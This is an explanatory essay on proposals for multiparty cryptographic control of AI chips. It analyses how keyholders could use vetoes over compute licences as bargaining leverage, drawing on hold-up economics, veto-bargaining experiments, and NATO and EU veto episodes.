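# Vetoes over AI Compute as Bargaining Leverage

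## What does it mean to hold a key to AI compute?

Multiparty control of AI compute is a proposed form of AI governance in which large numbers of AI chips run only while several separate parties consent. "Compute" means computing power, which in practice comes from thousands of connected data-centre chips of the kind Nvidia sells. Supporters hope that requiring consent from several governments, regulators or other bodies would keep any one of them from using the most powerful AI systems to seize power. But this also lets each party withhold consent for other purposes. An ally with a key can refuse to sign until it gets a better trade deal, and a faction with a key can stop a rival's lawful work.

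### Why chips, and why several signatures

Building a leading AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to confine, while chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on this difference. Large clusters are easy to detect because they use so much electricity, and chips can be kept behind a locked door. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a few firms dominate the key steps of production.

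*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI treaties, describes how narrow that production chain is. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step for AI chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. A lock built into chips at the factory would therefore reach nearly every new cluster in the world. Existing chips are harder to control because the lock would not affect chips made without it. The paper uses a count by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners.

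Whoever controls a lock on nearly all new AI chips has a great deal of power, which is why some people call for requiring several signatures. An off-switch held by one government would guard against misuse by everyone except that government. Sastry and colleagues gave an early description of the alternative, a "start switch" for large training runs that several parties would control through digital votes and vetoes. The chips would begin a job only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold the signing rights. The nearest precedent Sastry and colleagues offered was the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only when several authorised people take part.

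They called the idea speculative and said that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They noted that the scheme could diffuse power by stopping lone actors, but could also concentrate enormous power in every party with a veto. They also worried that a party cannot judge a training run without knowing something about it, and the details may be commercial secrets. This information also affects bargaining, since a signatory who knows what a run is for can guess what a delay would cost.

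Other authors took up the multilateral idea within months. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio hosts on his website, described chips that would check their own compliance with rules from a multilateral decision process. (A flexHEG is a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee": a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip, with a small processor inside that enforces the rules.) The fullest treatment of the international politics is *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which offers two reasons for sharing control. One is that no single state could bend the rules to its own politics if changing them required the consent of a range of states. The other is leverage, which states could gain through one of the paper's options, a mutual veto that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute. The paper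 predicts that states would not use the veto regularly, but that it would give those that have fallen behind a way to press the leaders to slow down or share technology. For some advocates, then, the bargaining power that comes with a key is one of the purposes of the design.

### One authorisation, step by step

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed circuit design for a lock of this kind. It proposes placing thousands of "security blocks" across each chip, each controlling a routine but essential operation, such as routing data packets left or right. A block works only while it has a positive "usage allowance", which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each authorised operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts and the chip produces wrong answers, making it useless until somebody tops up the allowance.

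Petrie leaves open who does the topping up. Combined with a rule that requires several signatures, it would go like this:

1. The block generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner sends it out with a request for permission.
2. Each *keyholder*, meaning a person or body whose approval counts towards permission, decides whether to sign. Signing takes a private key that only that keyholder has. Checking the signature takes only the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the chip.
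3. The signatures go back to the chip as an *operating licence*: a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops working or runs only limited tasks. Any channel will do for delivery, including a storage device carried by hand.
4. The chip compares the licence with the nonce, so that nobody can reuse an old licence, and counts the valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the counting rule in a few lines of pseudocode. They wrote it for firmware updates, but it would serve for licences too. The program skips any signer who is not on the authorised list, skips anyone it has already counted, tests the remaining signatures, and accepts as soon as the total reaches the required number.
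5. The allowance goes up, and the chip runs until the allowance is gone.

The chip stops if no new licence arrives, without anyone sending an "off" command. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch and chose it because no signal can reliably reach a stolen chip that is shielded and offline in an unknown place. The political consequence is that a keyholder can stop a cluster by doing nothing. Nothing at the chip distinguishes a deliberate refusal from a slow committee or a lost key.

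The shorter the licence, the more often the key holder can refuse to renew it. A three-month licence comes up for renewal four times a year, and a weekly one fifty-two times. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, which would leave time to repair a broken communication link. Petrie and Aarne discuss three months as an example, and note that shorter licences bring new rules into force sooner but burden operators more. Designs also differ in their *fallback*, which is what the chips may still do when consent lapses.

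All the cryptography in this procedure supports step 2, where people decide. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents through metered compute licences, treats the holder of the signing key as the governing authority, whether that is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholder representatives.

### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has built this system, even as a prototype. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative". Ansari's open questions include how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what should happen when a signatory stops responding. The last of these is the mildest form of the hostage problem.

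Ansari grades embedded off-switches one level above the complete system, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Licensing that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips gets the same grade, while simpler licensing that uses the security hardware in today's commercial chips counts as near-term. Chip area is not an obstacle, since Petrie estimates that 10,000 security blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100. Time is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a manufacturer starts work, chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

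Petrie lists the blocking of legitimate use among the threats that the design must prevent, but the countermeasures concern outsiders and accidents: backup copies in case someone destroys the keys, a quorum of signers in case someone steals one, and licences that last for days in case the network fails. None of these addresses a rightful keyholder who declines to sign. Ansari comes closer to this problem in discussing remote disablement, where the main objection is political. Many states would not accept a single point of geopolitical leverage over their chips, and nobody has worked out in detail how to distribute the authority.

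Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include licensing through chip firmware, and four require an authority's approval before training, although requiring approval from one authority differs from requiring it from several.

Companies and governments are introducing much simpler controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reported on 30 November that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where their chips are. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks a legal requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible", but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking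 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them. A location check shows where a chip is but does not make its use depend on anyone's consent. Permissions that expire exist mainly as paperwork, such as the export approvals that the Emirati company G42 has obtained through a string of concessions, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

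### Who can unlock, and who can lock

Most designs with several keyholders use a *threshold*, or k-of-n, rule: any k of the n keyholders can authorise use. The idea goes back to *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which shows how to divide a secret number into n pieces so that any k pieces reveal it and k − 1 pieces reveal nothing. The method works because k points determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most k − 1. The secret is the polynomial's value at zero, and each person receives a different point on the curve, so any k people can reconstruct it. With a multi-signature licence, each holder signs with a separate key and the chip counts the signatures, but any k holders can still authorise use.

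Shamir's "How to Share a Secret" recommends threshold schemes, in which any k of n shares can recover a secret, for groups of mutually suspicious people with conflicting interests. It warns that if everyone must consent, each member's veto can paralyse the group. With a suitable k and n, a large enough majority can take an action and a large enough minority can block it.

How large is large enough? Suppose m keyholders refuse. That leaves n − m who might sign, and the chips stay locked if n − m is smaller than k, in other words if m is greater than n − k. The smallest such number is n − k + 1. A group of that size or more is a *blocking coalition*. (*International Security Applications* puts the figure at n − k, which is one too few: if exactly n − k holders refuse, k remain, and k signatures unlock the chips.) A *veto holder* is a keyholder whose refusal alone is enough. For five keyholders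 with one vote each, the numbers are these:

| Signatures required (k) | Holders needed to unlock | Holders needed to lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Every row adds up to six, and in general to n + 1. Each extra signature required as protection against misuse reduces by one the number of holders needed to shut the chips down. Sastry and colleagues' start switch needs everyone's signature, which puts it in the bottom row, where every party holds a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a top-row arrangement, in which a licence from any one of a set of major states could suffice, so that disabling anybody's chips would take all of them. This deals very well with hostage-taking by a single state, but it doesn't stop a keyholder state from licensing its own chips for any use.

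Some states might hold more votes than others. If approval takes k of n votes, a state with n − k + 1 votes can veto alone. The same paper predicts that major states will bargain for this power, because a state without it might be unable to stop the others from writing rules against the chips or models it depends on.

### Three reasons not to sign

A *hold-up* is refusing consent to a use one has no real objection to, in order to get payment or some other concession. For example, suppose a hospital network runs the models that read its scans on a cluster of licensed chips, and the ninety-day licence needs signatures from all three members of an alliance. One ally has looked at the cluster and has no complaint about it, but lets the renewal date pass and tells the hospital's government that it will sign once the government drops a tariff on steel. If the licence needed only two of the three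 signatures, this ally could not block renewal unless another member also refused to sign.

The ally could make the same refusal for other reasons. If its inspectors have found that somebody is using the hospital's chips to develop a weapon, the refusal is a *sincere objection*, and it ends when the weapons work does. If the ally wants the hospital's technology to fail so that its own medical companies can overtake it, and no tariff cut or payment would persuade it to sign, the refusal is a *freeze*. In a freeze, a party refuses consent in order to stop a rival's legitimate use, and would keep refusing whatever it is offered.

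The test for telling these cases apart is what would bring the signature back. This is hard to apply from outside, because the chip registers the same missing signature in every case and an ally holding out for a tariff has good reason to talk about patient safety. The distinction matters because the hospital's government can end a hold-up by making a concession, at the risk of inviting another, whereas no concession would end a freeze.

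A set of keys can therefore fail in two ways. In a grab, keyholders provide enough signatures to license the chips for an illegitimate seizure of power. A group that might plausibly do this together is a *grab coalition*. In a hostage-taking, keyholders withhold enough signatures to shut down a legitimate user, and a group that might plausibly do this together, for gain or to harm a rival, is a *hold-out coalition*. If a license requires k of n signatures, preventing both failures requires a single k for which every grab coalition is smaller than k and every hold-out coalition is smaller than n − k + 1.

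## How much can a keyholder extract by refusing to sign?

In the hospital example, the ally could ask for a tariff cut because the hospital had already bought its chips and had nowhere else to run its models. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once someone has sunk money into an asset with no good substitute, anyone who can stop its use can demand a share of what it earns. The size of the share depends mainly on how many parties have a veto and on who loses less from a delay.

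### Why the demand comes after the money is spent

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use a printing press to illustrate the problem. Its owner rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers the $4,000 a day it costs to pay off the machine and the $1,500 it costs to run. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. The owner can refuse anything below $5,500 before buying the press, but once it is installed, the owner can't recover most of its cost, so the publisher can cut the rent to just over $3,500 without losing the press. The $2,000 difference is an "appropriable quasi-rent", the part of the owner's earnings that depends on one particular partner's cooperation. If there were no second customer, $3,000 would be at risk, because the owner would accept anything above the running costs plus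 the $1,000 a day that the machine could earn elsewhere.

The press owner can pressure the publisher too. A newspaper that can't print tonight loses tonight's sales, so the owner's threat to withdraw the press is credible even if withdrawing it would be illegal. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, because a book can wait for another printer. A keyholder dealing with a busy AI developer is in much the same position as a press owner dealing with a newspaper.

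Competition at the start doesn't remove the problem. The press owner may have had ten publishers to choose from before installing the machine, but has only one or two afterwards. The economist Oliver Williamson, whose work Klein and colleagues build on, called this "ex post small numbers opportunism". Likewise, a country deciding whether to buy licensed chips can bargain over who gets the keys, but it has much less to bargain with once its data centres are full of those chips. Moving the work to another cluster wouldn't help much, because the user would probably need signatures from the same keyholders there.

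Klein and colleagues doubt that a contract could forbid the sale of consent, since nobody can list every contingency in advance and courts are slow. They mention Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium and was still in litigation nearly three years later. A ninety-day licence would come up for renewal about a dozen times in that period. A press owner can also hide a hold-up by alleging breakdowns, and a keyholder could allege that its technical review is running late. In ordinary business, the fear of losing future custom deters many hold-ups that courts can't prevent, but that fear is weaker when the customer has nowhere else to go.

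Economists disagree about how often hold-up happens. Their favourite example has been the car-body maker Fisher Body, which supposedly used hold-up against General Motors in the 1920s. Chicago Unbound's contents page for an issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics*, *Volume 43, Number 1 (2000)*, lists four articles on the case, including "The Fable of Fisher Body" and one by Klein. The logic of hold-up doesn't depend on this case, but the dispute is a reason not to assume that every party with leverage uses it.

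### An equal split

Suppose a cluster is worth V to its user with a full licence and F under the fallback, so that V − F is at stake. Suppose also that m keyholders each have a veto. Full use then takes m + 1 agreements, counting the user's own, and no member of this group can do without any other. The simplest guess is that they share the stake equally. Each veto holder gets (V − F)/(m + 1), and together they take

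(V − F) × m/(m + 1).

The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing joint gains, gives the same answer. It assigns each party the average amount its arrival would add if the parties arrived one at a time in random order. Here there is no gain until the last party arrives, and each of the m + 1 parties is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/(m + 1) of the gain.

With V = 100 and F = 20, the split looks like this:

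| Veto holders (m) | Each takes | Together they take | The user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 72.7 | 27.3 |

The first veto reduces the user's payoff by 40, the second by another 13.3, and the fifth by only 2.7. A diplomat who cuts the number of vetoes from five to four therefore achieves very little, because most of the benefit comes from removing the last remaining veto. Here m counts veto holders, not keyholders. If the rule requires fewer signatures than there are keyholders, nobody has a veto and this formula no longer applies. Anything that raises F also reduces the amount to be divided.

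In the analysis so far, the cluster still runs and the vetoes only change who gets the money. But vetoes can do damage earlier, when somebody decides whether to build. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, illustrate this with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef only has to bargain with the tycoon, expects half of the 240, and learns the cuisine. If the skipper owns it, the chef also needs the skipper's agreement and expects only a third, or 80. That is less than the cost of learning, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine and nobody gets any of the 240.

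The same thing can happen to the cluster in the table. Say it costs 50 to build. With one veto holder, the user expects to keep 60 and builds it. With two, the user expects to keep 46.7 and doesn't build it, although the cluster would have been worth twice its cost. This assumes that the veto holders can't commit beforehand to a lower price, though they would all want to.

Users will also spend money to protect themselves. Klein and colleagues expect firms at risk of hold-up to keep standby facilities that would otherwise not be worthwhile, hold larger stocks, and avoid investments that tie them to one partner. For a compute user, the obvious standby facility is a store of older chips without the lock. Keeping such a store weakens the scheme, because those chips are also outside its protection against misuse.

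### Delay and the credibility of the threat

The equal split assumes that delay shrinks both sides' gains at the same rate. In the standard model of two parties who take turns making offers, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the more patient side gets more. If offers follow each other quickly, the keyholder's share of the stake is u/(u + h), where u is the rate at which delay shrinks the user's gains and h is the same rate for the keyholder. Equal rates give each side half. If the user's gains shrink by 3% a week and the keyholder's by 1%, the keyholder gets three-quarters, which is 60 of the 80 at stake.

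This is why a fast AI race makes a veto more valuable. A developer whose cluster stands idle for a month loses a month's work and may also fall behind a competitor, while the holder typically just waits a month longer for its concession. A university group reanalysing old climate data is in a position more like the book publisher's and can hold out for longer.

Refusing may itself cost the holder something, or benefit it. Let B stand for what the holder gains if the licence lapses, with a negative B for a loss. Any deal has to leave the holder with at least B and the user with at least F. If they split the rest equally, a single veto holder receives

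(V − F + B)/2.

A holder that is indifferent to the lapse gets 40, as before. If the holder is an ally that would lose 30 from the lapse, perhaps because its own hospitals use the same cluster or it expects retaliation, it can extract only 25. If it would lose 80, as much as the user, it can extract nothing. A commercial rival that would gain 30 from the lapse can extract 55. So who holds the veto matters about as much as how many vetoes there are.

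Work on committees supports this. In *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) studied negotiations that may break down after any failed round, leaving each player with a fixed sum. When everybody has to agree, players with a larger fallback sum get more in equilibrium. When a smaller majority is enough, they don't, presumably because the others can reach agreement without a player who demands more.

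Refusal also takes little effort, since the keyholder only has to let a licence expire, while the press owner has to send a crew to remove the machine.

### When each holder names its own price

All this assumes that the parties negotiate a deal together. With many users and several licensing bodies, each body might instead set its own fee or conditions, which leaves both users and keyholders worse off.

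Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, calls a resource an anticommons when several owners can each exclude others and nobody has an effective right to use it. An anticommons gets too little use, unlike an ordinary commons such as an open fishery, which gets too much. Heller's example was post-communist Moscow, where many shops stood empty while traders sold plenty of goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. The example is open to dispute. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, points out that a kiosk needs much less capital than a shop, which matters when credit is scarce, and that taxes, corruption and organised crime discouraged larger businesses.

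Buchanan and Yoon (2000) model the idea algebraically in *Symmetric Tragedies*. They imagine a car park that drivers can enter only with both a green ticket and a red one, each sold by a different person. For chips, the tickets correspond to signatures on a licence, each with a fee per chip-hour.

Let Q be the number of chip-hours in use and P the total fee, and let demand be P = a − bQ. With no fee, users take Q = a/b. Now n holders each set a fee p, taking the others' fees as given. A holder that raises its fee by a small amount earns that amount on each of the Q hours, but loses 1/b hours of custom for each unit of the increase, and each lost hour would have paid p. The gain and the loss balance when Q = p/b, so p = bQ. All n holders reason the same way, so the total fee is nbQ. Putting this into the demand equation gives nbQ = a − bQ, and so

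Q = (a/b)/(n + 1).

Each holder charges a/(n + 1), and use falls to 1/(n + 1) of the free-access level.

For example, suppose nobody will pay more than $6 for a chip-hour licence, and users would take 6,000 hours if licences were free. A single holder charges $3, users take 3,000 hours, and the holder collects $9,000. If there are five holders, each charges $1, so users pay $5 per hour and take only 1,000 hours, and the five collect $5,000 between them. Use and revenue are both lower than with a single holder because each of the five sets its fee without considering the sales the other four will lose.

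Buchanan and Yoon treat the single holder's outcome as efficient because their car park gets crowded and someone should ration it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a user running its own cluster. If one user's chip-hours don't interfere with another's, the first holder's fee already wastes half the potential use.

The two models differ on whether veto holders would rather work together. Under the equal split, five holders who bargain as a bloc count as one and take 40 instead of 67, so they prefer to stay separate. They prefer to combine under posted fees, where agreeing on a joint price earns the five of them $9,000 instead of $5,000. The user does better facing a bloc in both models, but keyholders who can coordinate on a price can probably also coordinate on a grab.

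Which model fits better depends on the setting. A government negotiating over one large national cluster resembles the equal split, while thousands of firms applying to several licensing offices look more like the car park. Buchanan and Yoon describe a real case of the second kind, in which an entrepreneur in Sardinia wanted to build a seaside resort with a hunting preserve and needed permits from several agencies, including the tourist board and the wildlife agency. The car park model assumes that the parties cannot practicably make side contracts. Where they can, the holders can agree on lower fees and everybody gains.

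### Hart and Moore's case against a second veto

Hart and Moore prove that at most one party should have a veto over an asset, which seems to rule out shared vetoes. Their proof relies on assumptions that only partly fit AI compute.

Their model has two dates. At the first, people make investments, such as learning a skill, that pay off later only if they have access to certain assets. They can't write a contract covering what happens later. At the second date, they bargain over the proceeds and divide them by the Shapley value. Since everybody shares the proceeds with others, everybody invests too little. The best way to assign control of the assets is the one that most reduces this underinvestment.

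Suppose Ann and Bob each have a veto over a machine. A group that includes Ann but not Bob can't use the machine without Bob, and the people outside the group can't use it without Ann, so neither side controls it. If control goes instead to Ann's group, and to any larger group that contains it, the members' investments become at least as valuable to them in bargaining as before. Nobody else loses any incentive to invest, because the outsiders couldn't have used the machine without Ann anyway. Investment rises or stays the same, and so does total value. So for any arrangement with two vetoes, there is one without two vetoes that is at least as good.

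A related result is that outsiders (people who add nothing to what the others can produce) should have no control rights, provided that the parties can assign control by lottery where it would otherwise be hard to balance. A foreign regulator with a key to somebody else's cluster looks a lot like such an outsider.

The result assumes that investments improve people's skills and not the asset. Hart and Moore say it may fail otherwise, and give the example of two people who build something together to sell. If one of them owns it outright, the other has no reason to help, so joint ownership may be better. A data centre is a physical asset, so this exception could justify shared control if allied states pay for one together. It does not justify sharing control with a keyholder that put no money in.

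They also assume that people underinvest. Hart and Moore note that if people are already investing too much, hold-ups may be good because they discourage investment. Somebody who thinks that AI companies are racing dangerously fast could therefore see a veto as a useful way to slow them down. But a veto discourages whatever investment the holder can exploit, which need not be the dangerous kind. It might deter investment in the hospital's scan reader more than in a secret weapons project, whose owners would try hardest to stay out of the licensing system.

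In the model, bargaining at the second date is free and everyone knows the stake, so nobody ever shuts the chips off. Real keyholders have to guess the stake. Suppose a holder believes it is 80 with probability 0.6 and 40 otherwise, and can make one final demand. Demanding 40 always works and brings in 40. Demanding 80 works with probability 0.6, for an average of 48. The holder therefore demands 80, and with probability 0.4 the licence lapses and the chips shut off, even though both sides would have gained from a deal.

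The largest gap in Hart and Moore's model is that nobody can use the asset to hurt people outside the bargain. Control rights serve only to encourage investment. The model therefore leaves out the benefit of a second veto that prevents a seizure of power, and the theorem can't show that such a veto is a mistake. It does show that the veto has a drawback to weigh against the protection. Hart says in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that splitting control rights between several owners is sometimes more efficient, but he is comparing a merger of two firms with leaving each its own assets, not considering a veto for two owners over the same asset.

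### Committees in the laboratory

Experiments can test some of this, because a veto is easy to create in a laboratory. In the usual design, a small committee divides a sum of money. One member proposes a split and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and someone makes a new proposal.

In theory, a veto player can extract a great deal. In a simple model, three members divide a sum of money, and each is equally likely to make the next proposal. Passing it takes two votes, including the veto player's. Let d be the fraction of the money that survives a failed vote, v the veto player's expected share and w each other member's, so that v + 2w = 1. When the veto player proposes, it buys one vote for dw and keeps the rest. When another member proposes, that member must give the veto player dv. So v = (1 − dw)/3 + 2dv/3, which gives v = (2 − d)/(6 − 5d). The veto player expects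 43% if half the money disappears after each failed vote, and 84% if only 5% disappears. As the loss from delay approaches zero, its share approaches 100%, which matches the conclusion in *Voting and Vetoing* (Winter 1994) that members without a veto earn nothing in equilibrium.

Players without a veto do badly because the veto player needs only one of them and can choose whichever asks for less. Ordinary keyholders are replaceable in the same way. If a licence needs three signatures and one of them must come from a particular state, that state will collect most of what can be extracted. Chip users are better off than ordinary keyholders, since nobody can run their cluster without them.

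Large losses from delay hurt the veto player in the formula but help the one in the newspaper example, because the losses fall on different parties. In the committee, delay shrinks the money for everybody, including a veto player that lets a vote fail. In the newspaper's case, nearly all of the loss falls on the publisher. An AI race makes a veto stronger only if the holder doesn't share much in the losses.

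Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, ran such committees with and without a veto player. According to Sung's *Dissertation abstract*, the money shrank by 50% after a failed proposal in "urgent" committees and by 5% in the others. Committees with a veto player took longer to agree, and so wasted more of the money. This delay is the important finding here, because in the simple theory the first proposal always passes. Proposers with a veto had much more power, and members without one were more willing to compromise.

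But licences need renewing, so concessions to a keyholder can accumulate. In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) had three-member committees, each with one veto player, repeatedly divide 60 tokens. If a proposal failed, the last agreed division stayed in force. Each game ended at random, after an average of about four rounds in "patient" committees and two in "impatient" ones. The veto player's share rose slowly in both. Divisions that gave the veto player most of the tokens made up 36% of outcomes in patient committees and 43% in impatient ones, and committees that had reached such a division left it in only 2 or 3% of rounds.

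Patience slowed the process. A patient member knows that a concession today weakens its position tomorrow, so it demands more in return. Veto players in patient committees proposed to give themselves about 8 tokens more than they already had, compared with nearly 13 in impatient ones. The theory failed in one respect, predicting that divisions giving all three members a decent share would break down at once. They survived 80% of rounds in patient committees and 55% in impatient ones.

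Nunnari's ratchet applies to only some concessions in AI licensing. When a licence lapses, the user gets the fallback, not the previous terms. But a permanent right of inspection or a transfer of technology stays with the keyholder and becomes the starting point for its next demand. In Nunnari's theory, a veto player that can never make proposals cannot improve on its initial share. A keyholder that can only approve or refuse is therefore less dangerous than one that can attach conditions.

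Vetoes look better in other experiments. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, three-member committees divided a budget whose size changed over time, so waiting was sometimes the right choice. Groups that needed unanimity were at least as efficient as those that needed a majority, and they seldom delayed without good reason. A majority can settle too early, because two members can split a small budget now and leave the third out. So vetoes don't always produce gridlock, at least when everybody has one and only money is at issue.

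People may also value a veto for its own sake. *Why do People Veto? (2000)* measured how much players would pay for three strengths of veto in a simple bargaining game. Players making offers feared a stronger veto more, but players holding the veto cared only about having one, not about how strong it was. If governments behave similarly, they may fight just as hard to keep a weak veto as a strong one.

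### Holders who don't want to be paid

Every figure so far applies only if the holder prefers a payment to a lapse. The price, (V − F + B)/2, rises with B until B exceeds V − F, and beyond that point the user and the holder can't agree on a price. With 80 at stake, for example, a rival that gains 90 from stopping the cluster won't sign for any sum the user would pay. A richer third party might still buy the signature, so this is not strictly a freeze, but it looks the same to the user. In a real freeze, B has no limit. The user then loses the whole 80, twice what a single hold-up would have cost.

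Several rivals can together make a deal impossible even if each has only a mild interest in the lapse. Suppose five veto holders would each gain 17 from the lapse, and the user has 80 at stake. Any one holder alone would sell its signature, but all five together need at least 85, so no deal is possible. Under the equal-split formula, the user would have paid the five holders 67 in total and the cluster would have run.

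Limits on payment can also lead a keyholder to block. Anesi and Bowen, in *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, model a committee that repeatedly chooses between a risky reform and a safe alternative. If no member has a veto, the committee can reach the best choice even when members can redistribute only small amounts. If any member has a veto, the committee can reach it only when they can redistribute enough. Governments often can't pay each other openly for a signature, because of the law or because voters would object, so a keyholder that would have sold its consent may block instead.

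Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge this limit in their own model. They write that people with the power to exclude may want something other than money, and that a "genuine zealot" may not respond to compensation. In the price theory, the only limit on the harm such a holder can do is the value of the use they can block. Cutting the number of vetoes from five to one helps little if the zealot holds the remaining one.

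## What have allies, international bodies and minority factions done with vetoes?

Operating licences for AI chips do not exist yet, so the precedents come from vetoes over other things. Allies, members of international bodies and small political factions have often used such vetoes to seek concessions. Some got what they asked for, and one gave up after ten months with nothing. In several cases a concession followed the veto, but nobody can show that the veto caused it.

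### Turkey, Sweden and the F-16s

Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Every existing member must ratify a new one, so each of the thirty allies had a veto. All but Turkey and Hungary ratified within three months of signing the accession protocol.

Turkey's first demands concerned security and had some bearing on whether Sweden would make a good ally. President Erdoğan's government accused Sweden of sheltering members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group that was fighting the Turkish state, and objected to Swedish limits on arms exports to Turkey. At a NATO summit that June, Sweden promised to act on both complaints, and it later passed a tougher anti-terrorism law.

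Turkey also wanted American F-16 fighter jets, which had nothing to do with Sweden. It had been trying to buy them since 2021, before Sweden applied, according to Bloomberg's *US Approves F-16 Sale to Turkey After NATO-Sweden Accord* (2024). (The World Court had advised in 1948 that a state may not attach outside conditions to its vote on admitting a new UN member, but that opinion didn't cover NATO.)

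Turkey ratified Sweden's NATO membership in January 2024, about twenty months after Sweden applied. The day before Erdoğan signed the ratification, President Biden wrote to congressional leaders that the formal process for selling F-16s to Turkey would begin once Turkey had completed its part in Sweden's accession, according to JURIST's *Türkiye formally endorses Sweden NATO membership after Erdogan approves parliamentary ratification* (2024). The State Department approved the sale within hours of receiving Turkey's ratification papers. WTOP's *US approves F-16 fighter jet sale to Turkey, F-35s to Greece* (2024) put the deal at $23 billion, for 40 new aircraft and equipment to modernise 79 old ones. Greece, Turkey's regional rival, got approval for $8.6 billion of F-35s the same evening.

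Turkey used its veto over Sweden's NATO accession to get the jets, but the American side also had a veto, over the sale. The State Department said that Biden had long supported the sale and that some members of Congress were holding out for Sweden's admission, Daily Sabah reported. One of them was Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and used his power to hold up large arms sales to press for Sweden's admission. In the committee's *Chair Cardin welcomes Turkey's action on Sweden's NATO accession*, he said that approval of the jets had been contingent on Turkey's vote.

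Nobody can observe what would have happened to the jet sale if Sweden had never applied to join NATO, so Turkey's gain from its veto can't be measured directly. PISM (2024), a Polish foreign-policy institute, points to another possible influence on the sale: Turkey's critics in Congress softened their tone after Erdoğan visited Greece in late 2023. The United States also gave up little, because it was selling the jets at full price to an ally it already wanted to arm.

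The other allies could not admit Sweden without Turkey's approval. The most they could do was admit Finland alone, in April 2023, after Turkey dropped its objection to Finland. Hungary ratified Sweden's membership a month after Turkey did, and a few days after agreeing to buy four more Swedish Gripen fighters.

### Hungary and the European Union

The EU needs unanimity to impose sanctions, change its long-term budget or admit a member. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until 2026, used his veto more persistently than any other leader. Verfassungsblog (2026) lists the occasions. In 2022 Hungary blocked a loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on companies while it was fighting the European Commission over EU funds frozen on rule-of-law grounds. The dispute ended in a package deal that December. Hungary lifted both vetoes, and the other governments approved its plan for spending pandemic recovery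 money and froze €6.3 billion of other funds instead of the €7.5 billion the Commission had proposed.

A year later Orbán threatened to block both a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine and the opening of talks on Ukraine's EU membership. On 13 December 2023, the day before the summit was due to start, the Commission decided that Hungary's judicial reforms met its conditions, which made Hungary eligible for about €10.2 billion. At the summit Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders approved the membership talks. Hungary kept blocking the €50 billion until February.

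Zsiros (2026) reports in *EU court challenges controversial €10.2bn payment to Hungary* that some members of the European Parliament suspected the Commission of paying for Orbán's absence, and that the Commission denied any deal. The Commission maintained that Hungary had earned the money. Its justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, said the reforms were in "full compliance" with what the two sides had agreed, according to DW's *European Commission unfreezes billions in funds for Hungary* (2023). The release also followed nearly a year of negotiation, and about €21 billion stayed frozen, as Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) noted.

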